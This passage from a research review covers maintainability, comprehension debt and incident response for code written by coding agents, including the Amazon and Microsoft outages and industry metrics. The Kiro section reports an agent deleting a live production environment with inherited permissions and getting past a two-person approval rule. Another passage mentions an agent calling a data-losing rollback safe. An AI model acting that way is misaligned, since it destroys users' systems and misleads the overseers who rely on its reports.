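With the original function, a mistyped code stops the program before it can order anything, but with the agent's version, the shop orders a product that doesn't exist. The second agent took zero to mean "sold out", which is reasonable given the function's name. Anyone who investigates the strange order will probably start with `restock`, which placed it, although `stock_level` suppressed the error.

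The study's real cases are similar. In one, the human-written function returned zero to indicate that an operation had failed, while the agent's version printed certain errors and continued. In another, the agent's version did not store the latest heartbeat (a regular signal that a program is still running), so after the later change, the code returned an empty date.

This is a real drawback of building on agent code, but it isn't clear that poor internal quality is the cause. The two versions of `stock_level` are equally easy to read, but they behave differently on an input that no test covers. A test that used a mistyped code as input would have caught the difference without any refactoring. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, because developers wrote the later tests with the human code in mind, so an agent's version can fail them by departing from behaviour that its instructions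 never mentioned.

Changed checks also explain only some of the failures. The researchers had a model examine 262 cases in which human code won and the agent's first version differed from it in more than style. The model judged that in 20.6% of them, the difference had survived the later edit and caused the failing test. The study did not establish what caused the failures in most of the other cases.

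*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, running each later task from both the developers' version of a project and the agent's version. It also finds that tests that start from developers' code overstate how well agents do when they work on their own.

### The amount of code an agent has to understand

*Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) examines size rather than tidiness. Its benchmark, CABRA, generates programs from scratch, so the researchers could enlarge one aspect of a task and keep the rest fixed.

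The first results support the idea that agents don't tire. Language models without tools did worse as the number of functions to edit or search through rose from 5 to 200. Six agents stayed close to perfect because they could write a short script to make the edits or find the function they needed. They did worse only when the task had a very long list of separate instructions.

The researchers then designed a task that is hard to script. The agent gets two classes (units that group related code) and has to move everything they have in common into a shared parent class, leaving only the differences behind. This is a tiny invented version:

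```python
class A:
    def run(self, x, y):
        a = x + y
        b = 3 * a
        return b - x

class B:
    def run(self, x, y):
        total = y + x
        m = total + total + total
        return m + x
```

The first two lines of each function compute the same values in different ways, so they belong in the parent class. Only the last line computes something different. An agent won't find this duplication with a text search, because it has to work out what each line computes and compare it with the lines in the other class.

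The agents' accuracy fell as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200. They preserved the program's behaviour in more than 90% of cases. When they failed, it was mostly because they didn't recognise duplicated lines as equivalent and left them in place.

Among the changes the researchers made to disguise 50-line programs, changing the variable names did the most harm. Names made no significant difference in Daxerer and colleagues' much shorter programs, so they may matter more when there is too much code to work through line by line.

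CABRA's programs are artificial, but agents do write near-identical helper functions in different files, as the developer on Cook's blog complained. If one copy has a bug, the next agent has to recognise the other copies to fix them all. Needlessly long code also gives the agent more to understand.

The evidence from real issues is weaker. Balepur and colleagues examined agents' work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from Python projects. Success had a correlation of −0.200 with the number of times an agent read or analysed code, and −0.159 with the number of lines it edited. Squaring these correlations shows that they account for 4% and 2.5% of the variation in success. It is also unclear whether more reading causes failure, since an agent that is stuck for some other reason will probably read more code.

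### Code that agents extend repeatedly

Small problems could add up when agents keep extending their own code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. The agent starts each later stage with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it.

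The researchers measured how far complexity had piled up in a few large functions, which they call erosion. They used cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each added condition or loop:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 200. The program also has ten functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, which gives each a mass of 20. The program's erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5.

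Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. The share of lines that were duplicated or needlessly wordy averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for the projects. Human code decays more slowly, with erosion rising in 53% of the projects. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by repeating nearly the same code for each of seven options.

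None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the stages. From the first stage to the last, the share of solutions that passed the tests of the main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per stage more than doubled.

The agents' code got worse and they failed more often, but that doesn't mean the worse code caused the failures. As *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* points out, the result of a later task in a sequence depends on how hard the task is as well as on the code it starts from. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion dropped from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, erosion dropped from 0.64 to 0.42 and that share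 stayed at 11.2%. If erosion were the main cause of failure, the models should have passed every test more often when it dropped.

Agents also struggle with long sequences of changes in other benchmarks. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models and found that they struggled most to avoid breaking features that already worked. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) chained agents' work across 98 milestones in the development of real projects, and Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%. Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests showed that newer models still have this problem.

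### Whether stronger models tolerate worse code

Some evidence suggests that better models will cope with worse code. In the CodeHealth experiment, the gap between healthy and unhealthy files was 9 to 15 percentage points for the smaller models, about 3 for Sonnet 4.5 and about 1 for Claude Code. In Daxerer and colleagues' rewritten programs, awkward code misled two cheaper models but not GPT-6.1 Sol. Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on tidy and untidy code in Trivedi and Schmitt's pairs.

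The CodeThread results don't fit this pattern as well. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 solved the most issues when starting from human code (74.7%), and its solve rate fell the most when it started from agent code. GPT-5 solved the fewest from human code (62.6%) and had the smallest drop. In CABRA, accuracy on the class-merging task fell for a group of agents that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Those two models are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, and the models in CodeThread and the CodeHealth experiment are older still, so the effect on the best current agents could be much smaller.

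Stronger models might also write better code, which would leave less disorder to tolerate. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

A stronger model is likely to help most with code that is merely long or tangled, because everything it needs is in the code. It would probably also notice that `stock_level` returns zero for an unknown product, and add a check before ordering. But as with the shop's discount lookup, it couldn't learn from the code or the logs whether the zero was deliberate or which product code had been mistyped.

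## How well people understand code that agents wrote

Much of the worry about unread code comes from the belief that writing a program gives the writer knowledge that the program itself does not contain. For example, if a person writes a function that returns zero for an unknown product, a colleague can later ask them whether the zero was deliberate, but if an agent writes it, the person who prompted the agent may never have considered the question.

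In "Programming as Theory Building" (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of the program, which the code and documents only partly record. Someone who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why that part is written the way it is. They can also tell where a new feature belongs.

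In one of Naur's examples, programmers who had worked on an industrial monitoring system since its design diagnosed faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code. They could not think of any other documentation that would help them. Programmers elsewhere had full documentation and guidance, but kept running into trouble because they did not understand the system well enough. In the other example, a team extending another team's compiler proposed changes that would have ruined its design, although the documentation discussed the features they should have used. The team that wrote the compiler saw the problem at once.

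Naur thought that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that a new team may do better to solve the problem from scratch than to revive the old code. The argument for having agents regenerate code is similar, but Naur wanted people to do the rewriting because they would acquire a theory by doing it.

### Comprehension debt and technical debt

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of technical debt as design or implementation choices that are convenient now but make later changes harder or impossible. These choices are in the code, so whoever takes over the code also takes over the debt. Comprehension debt depends on how well people understand the code, so it can rise suddenly when an engineer resigns, even if the code hasn't changed.

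*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines comprehension debt as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites the narrower definition introduced earlier, which counts only missing understanding that people need for their work. Under that definition, unread code adds to the debt only if somebody needs to understand it, so a team can also reduce its debt by needing to understand less, as teams that leave diagnosis to agents hope to do.

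Osmani argues that technical debt shows up as slow builds and tangled dependencies, while comprehension debt can grow unnoticed even when the code is tidy and the tests pass. The researcher Margaret-Anne Storey gives the example of a student team that, in the seventh week of a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The main problem, more than messy code, was that nobody on the team could explain the reasons for its design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

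### Finding errors in code written minutes earlier

Oertel and colleagues tested whether people understand code less well when a chatbot helps them write it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with help from a chatbot (the open model Qwen3-32B), and only read the description of a third. The tasks were to remove a line break from the end of a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate invoices.

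The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participants, who had not expected this, had to find the errors by reading:

| | Code they wrote alone | Code they wrote with the chatbot | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
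| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People were therefore 20% faster with code they had written alone and found 11% more of the errors, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. The difference in time per error was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The chatbot had also cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to 14 and a half. Saving those ten minutes would be worth the extra thirty seconds spent finding errors if people had not also missed more of them.

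Memory explains part of the advantage. Participants said they found 59.3% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the chatbot code. Remembering the original helps when a researcher has just altered a correct program, but a production bug has often been there since the author wrote the code, leaving no correct version to remember.

The third column, for unseen code, may be the best guide to teams that don't read their agents' code, because people in the chatbot condition had at least written prompts, pasted in the answers and tested them. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimated that each error took 32.5 seconds to find in code written alone, 41.6 seconds in chatbot code and 87.2 seconds in unseen code. On these figures, people who worked with a chatbot kept most of the speed advantage that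 people who wrote the code alone had over those who had never seen it.

Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them stopped when the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

### Building a program with an agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot in a study of 54 computer science students. The students had 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

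The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own programs, without access to the code apart from any snippet in the question:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
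| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

The agent users did little better at recognising their own code than the 50% they would have scored by guessing between two snippets. Recall may not matter much in an incident, though, because an engineer can open the file. The questions about changes are the closest to debugging, and the groups did equally well on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code worked. The gap on questions about what a snippet is for is more worrying, because the students could see the snippet when they answered.

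In the final task, all the students had twenty minutes to extend their own games, using only the chatbot. They had to add a new way to win, colours for the symbols and a reset button. The two groups scored about the same. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the agent users' better starting code raised their scores by 18 percentage points, but their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates rely on correlations, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not the students' understanding.

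Students who used the agent built equally accurate first versions whether they knew a little or a lot about web programming, but those who knew little understood their programs less well. A working program was therefore poor evidence that the student who built it could explain it.

The quality of agent-written code may matter to the people who read it. Agent users whose JavaScript files were shorter and had a smaller share of comments scored higher on the questions. But there were only 27 agent users, so this is weak evidence, and other students said comments and well-named functions had made their code easier to extend.

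### Debugging with a newly learned library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied what developers learn about a tool while using AI. They recruited 52 developers who did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two exercises. One group had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request, and the other worked without AI.

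Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked developers to identify and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin included these questions because people need this skill to notice when AI-written code is wrong and work out why it fails. They attribute the advantage of the group that worked without AI to having run into errors and fixed them without help. If they are right, an agent that spares its user every error also takes away the practice the user needs to debug later failures.

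### Ways of working that preserve understanding

Averages hide large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six styles:

| How they used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions until they understood it | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | 24 min |
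| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write everything | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant find and fix the errors | 24% | 31 min |

People who used the assistant in the first three ways did about as well as those without AI, or better. Those who used it for debugging took the longest and learned the least. Each average covers only a handful of people. Someone who is already struggling may also be more likely to ask for repeated fixes, so using the assistant for debugging may not have caused the low score.

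Balepur and colleagues similarly found that students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 77.7% on the questions, while those who let changes through by typing another prompt averaged 61.5%. Students who described the code they wanted in technical terms also did better than those who pasted in the assignment. But the more careful students had scored higher on an earlier web programming test, which may explain some of the difference, and they still averaged lower than the chatbot group.

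In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to find each error if they had used more of the chatbot's lines in their solution or copied more of the task description into their prompts. Seven participants said in interviews that they now ask for less code at a time because of such problems.

### Trials that found no gap

The largest trial of how well people can work with AI-assisted code found no harm. Borg and colleagues ran it with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with an assistant took a median of 30.7% less time. New developers were then randomly assigned to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. Their speed and the quality of their code did not differ significantly between programs written with AI help and those written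 without it.

This is good evidence against the claim that AI-assisted code is harder for a stranger to work on. Borg and colleagues looked for technical debt in the code and found no increase. Neither group in the second phase had written the code it was extending, so there was no author's knowledge for AI use to reduce. The finding is therefore compatible with the result from Oertel and colleagues, who measured comprehension debt in people working with code they had written themselves.

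The trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, when developers using AI still directed the work in small steps. The second task was also to add features to a working program, which may require a different kind of understanding from finding an unknown fault.

Two smaller studies, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, looked at comprehension directly. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They performed better with it but understood the codebase no better, although those who often checked its output tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. The participants who relied on AI to lead the work did well only while they had it. With so few participants, either study could easily have missed a gap as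 small as the one between self-written and chatbot code in Oertel and colleagues' experiment.

### From a single method to a large system

Most of these experiments used tiny programs. Each of Oertel and colleagues' tasks required one method, the agent users' games had about 125 lines of JavaScript, and both exercises in the Trio study fitted into 35 minutes. By contrast, the messaging software in Pinto's study of database incidents had about 406,000 lines. Balepur and colleagues tested 54 people, all students, soon after they had finished writing.

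The loss of understanding could be larger in a real system. Rereading a ten-line method takes seconds, but a decision that affects forty files is hard to reconstruct from any one of them. In Oertel and colleagues' interviews, three participants saw little or no difference in tasks this small but expected a larger one in larger tasks.

The loss of understanding may be smaller because engineers at large companies have always had to debug code that somebody else wrote, and authors forget their work or leave. An engineer who never knew a service doesn't lose an understanding of it when an agent writes the latest version, but the team may no longer have anyone who does know it.

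The experiments also used models that are weak by current standards. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could improve or worsen understanding. Its code needs less correction, so users have less reason to study it, but the code may also be closer to what they expect.

### When the code fails at night

Gaps in understanding matter more during an incident. Great Circle, a consultancy on incident management, distinguishes between knowing code well enough to work on it during the day and knowing it well enough to reason about how it could fail at three in the morning. In ordinary development, an engineer who does not understand a function can read it, run a few experiments or leave it until tomorrow, but during an incident customers are waiting while the engineer reads.

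During an incident, the on-call engineer also brings in colleagues who know other services, and they have to combine what they know into one account of the failure. If each team has only a rough idea of its own service, they may all believe that the fault lies somewhere else. Great Circle argues that as AI writes more of a codebase, a response team knows a smaller share of it well enough to debug under pressure, even if each piece of code is fine.

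Finding the code's author used to be a shortcut for responders. The `git blame` command shows who last changed each line of a file. In Maestro's podcast episode *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache, who works at the incident-management company Rootly, acts out a call in which a responder uses the command and asks the developer it names for help. The command still names a developer, but that developer may have only prompted an AI and may not know how the code works.

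Some teams now wake an engineer only when a fix is ready for review. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) features Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, whose 22 engineers ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. In Dhandala's scheme, an agent investigates the failure, writes a fix and then pages a person to review it. Dhandala would trust an agent with this today but would not have six months earlier. However, the reviewer has just woken up and has to judge a change to code that probably nobody on the team has read.

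In *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, Allspaw (2026) imagines how relying on an agent's diagnosis could go wrong. Experienced engineers learn to check the diagnosis against what they know of the system. Newer engineers, who have had the agent since their first day, accept its answer as the diagnosis. One night the agent confidently mistakes an uncommon problem for a common one that resembles it, and an engineer applies the wrong fix. Afterwards the company concludes that the engineer should have checked, although it had rewarded fast resolution and never set aside time for checking. The scenario is invented, but the agents in the diagnosis tests did stop at plausible explanations.

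### Losing practice with routine failures

An engineer can also learn how a system works by repairing it. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that responders safely learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents. If agents resolve those incidents, people get less practice but still have to take over when an agent can't fix a failure. Kalache predicts that most incidents will become shorter while complex ones will take much longer.

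The argument goes back to "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the operators of automated industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more skill but get less chance to practise it. Bainbridge also worried that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand. A talk published by InfoQ applies this concern to software, where later engineers may never acquire the skills today's engineers use to supervise the automation.

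A company that tracked only its average resolution time could miss the change Kalache predicts. Suppose that a company has 90 routine incidents a year, each lasting one hour, and 10 complex ones lasting five hours. The average is 84 minutes. Agents then cut the routine incidents to ten minutes each, but the complex ones take engineers ten hours because they are out of practice. The average falls to 69 minutes, although the worst incidents now last twice as long. (These numbers are invented.)

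Looking only at the incidents that people still handle would be misleading in the opposite direction. Without the easy incidents, the average length would rise even if nobody had lost any skill. A fair test would compare equally hard incidents before and after. Neither Kalache nor engineers at PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, offer such a comparison. The PagerDuty engineers warn that agents will take away the "easy" repetitions that teach people to handle incidents. Shen and Tamkin's result gives the prediction some support, but it concerns people learning something new rather than experienced people forgetting what they know.

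Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make agents the first responders to incidents. Tane has founded a company to build on the idea. An agent would page a person only for a novel problem, and would already have assembled the evidence. Engineers would sleep better, and the evidence should save them time. But they would see only the failures that the automation could not handle, as Bainbridge described. Hochstein adds that the agents are themselves extremely complex software. An engineer may therefore have to understand what the agent has already done to the system as well as the original fault.

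The usual remedy is deliberate practice. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control and simulation, and Kalache points to airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures in simulators because they may never experience one in flight. Rootly has helped build a simulated shop outage for engineers to manage. Great Circle recommends a simpler exercise, in which a team spends the last ten minutes of a weekly meeting talking through an imagined failure, as Google's reliability engineers have done for years. It also recommends that engineers practise on systems they do not know.

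### Asking an agent to explain the code

Perhaps nobody needs to remember how the code works, since an agent can read an unfamiliar function and explain it in seconds. A fair objection to the quizzes is that they measured what people knew without AI, whereas someone responding to an incident would normally have an agent to ask.

The experiments give mixed evidence on whether explanations help. In the Trio study, the developers who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it scored highest. But the six students in Balepur and colleagues' study who asked their agent to explain the codebase averaged 63.5% on the questions, no better than the students who pasted in the assignment. The agent also summarised its edits for everyone who used it, yet its users understood their programs less well than the chatbot group did. Explanations seem to help people who work through them, but a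 responder may not have time to do that. None of these experiments tested how well people can find a production fault with the help of an agent's explanation.

A responder also has to judge whether the explanation is right. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says that AI is superhuman at going through logs and traces but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. An engineer who knows the system may notice when an agent has confused the two. Kalache doubts that anyone can learn to do this from explanations alone, any more than they could learn tennis by watching Serena Williams.

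Even a correct explanation may leave out the reasons that Naur thought mattered, such as whether anyone intended `stock_level` to return zero. Teams could record such reasons by keeping the transcripts of their agents' sessions. But a recorded reason can be wrong. Pinto's agent, for example, wrote a comment calling its rollback safe, even though the rollback loses data.

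## Incidents and defects in organisations that use coding agents

In the experiments, agents did somewhat worse when they built on agent-written code, and people missed more errors in programs they had not written. If these effects matter in practice, companies that rely on agents should have more production failures or take longer to repair them. Few companies publish enough of their incident records for outsiders to check this. In the best-known case, Amazon and the press disagree about AI's role in a series of outages.

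### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's online store had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. In one of them, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a faulty "software code deployment".

The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note for the meeting listed among the contributing factors new uses of generative AI for which the company had not fully established safeguards. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a large part of the system, and named "Gen-AI assisted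 changes" among the causes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trend went back to the third quarter of the previous year and that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions of the note.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who runs Amazon's shopping infrastructure, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for releases that affect the most critical parts of the shop. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company also began a 90-day reset of its code safety practices.

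Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The briefing note covered AI-assisted changes over several months, while Amazon's reply covers one week and focuses on AI-written code. If an engineer follows an agent's advice but writes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The two sides do disagree about the sign-off rule and about whether there was a trend. Outsiders can't tell whether there was one, because the briefing note did not specify which incidents the meeting would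 discuss. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has released no data that would let others check this, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

Even on the reading least favourable to Amazon, the case is weak evidence about code quality. It would show that AI was involved in some failed changes, but not that disordered code caused the failures or slowed the diagnosis. The only cause Amazon has described is a document that no longer matched the system. The Thoughtworks article gave this risk as a reason to trust code over documents.

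### The dispute over Kiro

An earlier dispute concerns Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. The Daily Perspective's *Amazon's Blame Game* (2026) describes two AWS incidents in December 2025 that reportedly involved Kiro, including a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error and access controls. CoreProse, which relies on other outlets' reports, says Kiro deleted and recreated the production environment of a service that customers use to calculate their AWS costs. It says the agent had inherited elevated permissions and got past a rule that two people must approve such an action. Amazon at first called AI's involvement "coincidental".

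Both articles are second-hand, so the details could be wrong. If they are right, the outage happened only because an agent chose to delete a live environment and its permissions allowed it. Amazon's explanation focuses on the permissions. A person with the same access could have done the same damage, but might not have chosen to. Either way, cleaner code would not have prevented the outage. The case resembles the deletion of PocketOS's production database, where nobody had enforced a limit on what the agent could reach.

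### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

Large outages also happen without agents. Several large organisations had serious technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked. One was an outage of Microsoft 365, which includes Microsoft's e-mail and office software. Microsoft said that AI did not cause the outage.

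In a preliminary report on 15 November, Microsoft traced the failure to a July update to the gateway servers through which users connect to their e-mail (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In its final report on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) also blamed a latent Windows defect specific to the configuration that its e-mail service used.

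The defect was a form of lock contention. When too many parts of a program compete for the same lock, a server can use up its processor time and memory without getting much done. The problem was worse on newer servers, whose processors have more cores and so run more work at the same time. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines with fewer cores.

On 12 November the gateways were carrying extra traffic from Microsoft Teams while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. (The preliminary report attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but the final report attributes it to planned maintenance.) When North American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's systems moved the frozen servers' traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November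 2026* dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day.

Restarting the servers did not help, because they received so much waiting traffic that they froze again. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company could not quickly reverse the change with its normal rollback or feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off), because the defect was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began installing it at 07:20 UTC, fifteen hours after the outage started.

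Most of the incidents in Microsoft's earlier studies were resolved without a code fix, but in this one engineers had to identify the faulty code before they could restore the service. The incident did not involve AI, but it supports the claim that some failures need an explanation. It also shows why it is hard to tell from a few outages whether agents are at fault. A company that adopted agents in August and had a failure like this in November might easily suspect them, even though the defect predated their adoption.

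### Total incidents and incidents per change

To find out whether agents make failures more common, researchers have to count failures over many changes. They can report the total or the number per change. If the number of changes grows, total failures can rise while failures per change fall.

Suppose a company releases 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 cause an incident. It then adopts agents and doubles its output. These are three possible results:

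| | Changes a month | Incidents per 100 changes | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 2.0 | 20 |
| With agents, equally risky changes | 2,000 | 2.0 | 40 |
| With agents, somewhat safer changes | 2,000 | 1.5 | 30 |
| With agents, changes half as risky | 2,000 | 1.0 | 20 |

In the third row, incidents per change fall by 25% but total incidents rise by 50%, so the company can truthfully say its changes are safer even though its customers see more incidents. The rate per change is the better measure of how carefully the company works. The total matters more to users and on-call engineers, and it determines how often somebody has to diagnose a failure.

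The rate can also improve when the code is no better. Some incidents, such as disk failures, are unrelated to that month's releases, so if a company divides all its incidents by the number of changes, the rate will fall as output grows.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of these effects in a real organisation. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

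Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI adoption and use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

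They used reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, as a sign of quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise when a developer adopted AI. But the number of reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. The company therefore fits the third row of the table, with a lower rate and a higher total.

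Bug fixes grew faster than either, to 2.6 times their earlier level. The researchers could not tell whether AI was helping developers clear a backlog of old bugs or developers were repairing new ones. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could match a fix to an earlier change only by author and repository, not by file.

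Reverts are also an imperfect count of mistakes. Somebody has to notice a problem while it is still practical to undo the change, which Microsoft did not do with its July update. Developers may also choose a revert less often if an agent can write a correction in a few minutes, and the mistakes they correct this way will appear among the bug fixes.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and his colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability. They also regard the company as a nearly ideal place to adopt AI, because it had many new repositories and did not limit spending on AI tools.

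### The Faros figures

A much larger dataset does include incidents. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters in which developers used AI least with the two in which they used it most:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
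| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros emphasises the last figure most, and takes it to mean that a merged change is now more than three times as likely to cause an incident. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If monthly incidents rose to 1.579 times their earlier level and incidents per pull request rose to 3.427 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54% (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46). But each developer merged 16.2% more pull requests, so if the figures describe the same teams, those teams must have lost about 60% of their developers.

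The figures probably come from different groups of teams. Faros reports any measure for which it has data from at least six companies, and not every company records incidents in the same way. A few teams that started with hardly any incidents could also have pushed up the average.

The other figures make a rise of about a third more plausible than a tripling. If team sizes stayed about the same, 57.9% more incidents from 16.2% more pull requests means 36% more incidents per pull request. The same calculation for bugs gives 33%, close to the 28.7% that Faros reports. Pull requests also grew in size by half, so the number of bugs per changed line may have fallen. Faros plans to examine in a later edition whether larger pull requests explain the deterioration.

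A rise of 57.9% in monthly incidents would still be serious for users, but these data can't show that AI caused it. Faros had no comparison group like the one in He and colleagues' study, so other changes as teams adopted AI, such as layoffs or customer growth, could have contributed. The report also mostly covers developers using AI tools. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own initiative, so the figures don't describe companies that have stopped reading code.

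Faros sells a platform for measuring engineering work, and its report recommends the kind of controls on agents that such a platform supports. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, finds it reassuring that organisations with competing commercial interests keep reporting more output and lower quality. But competitors can all gain customers when engineering managers worry about quality.

### Surveys of engineers

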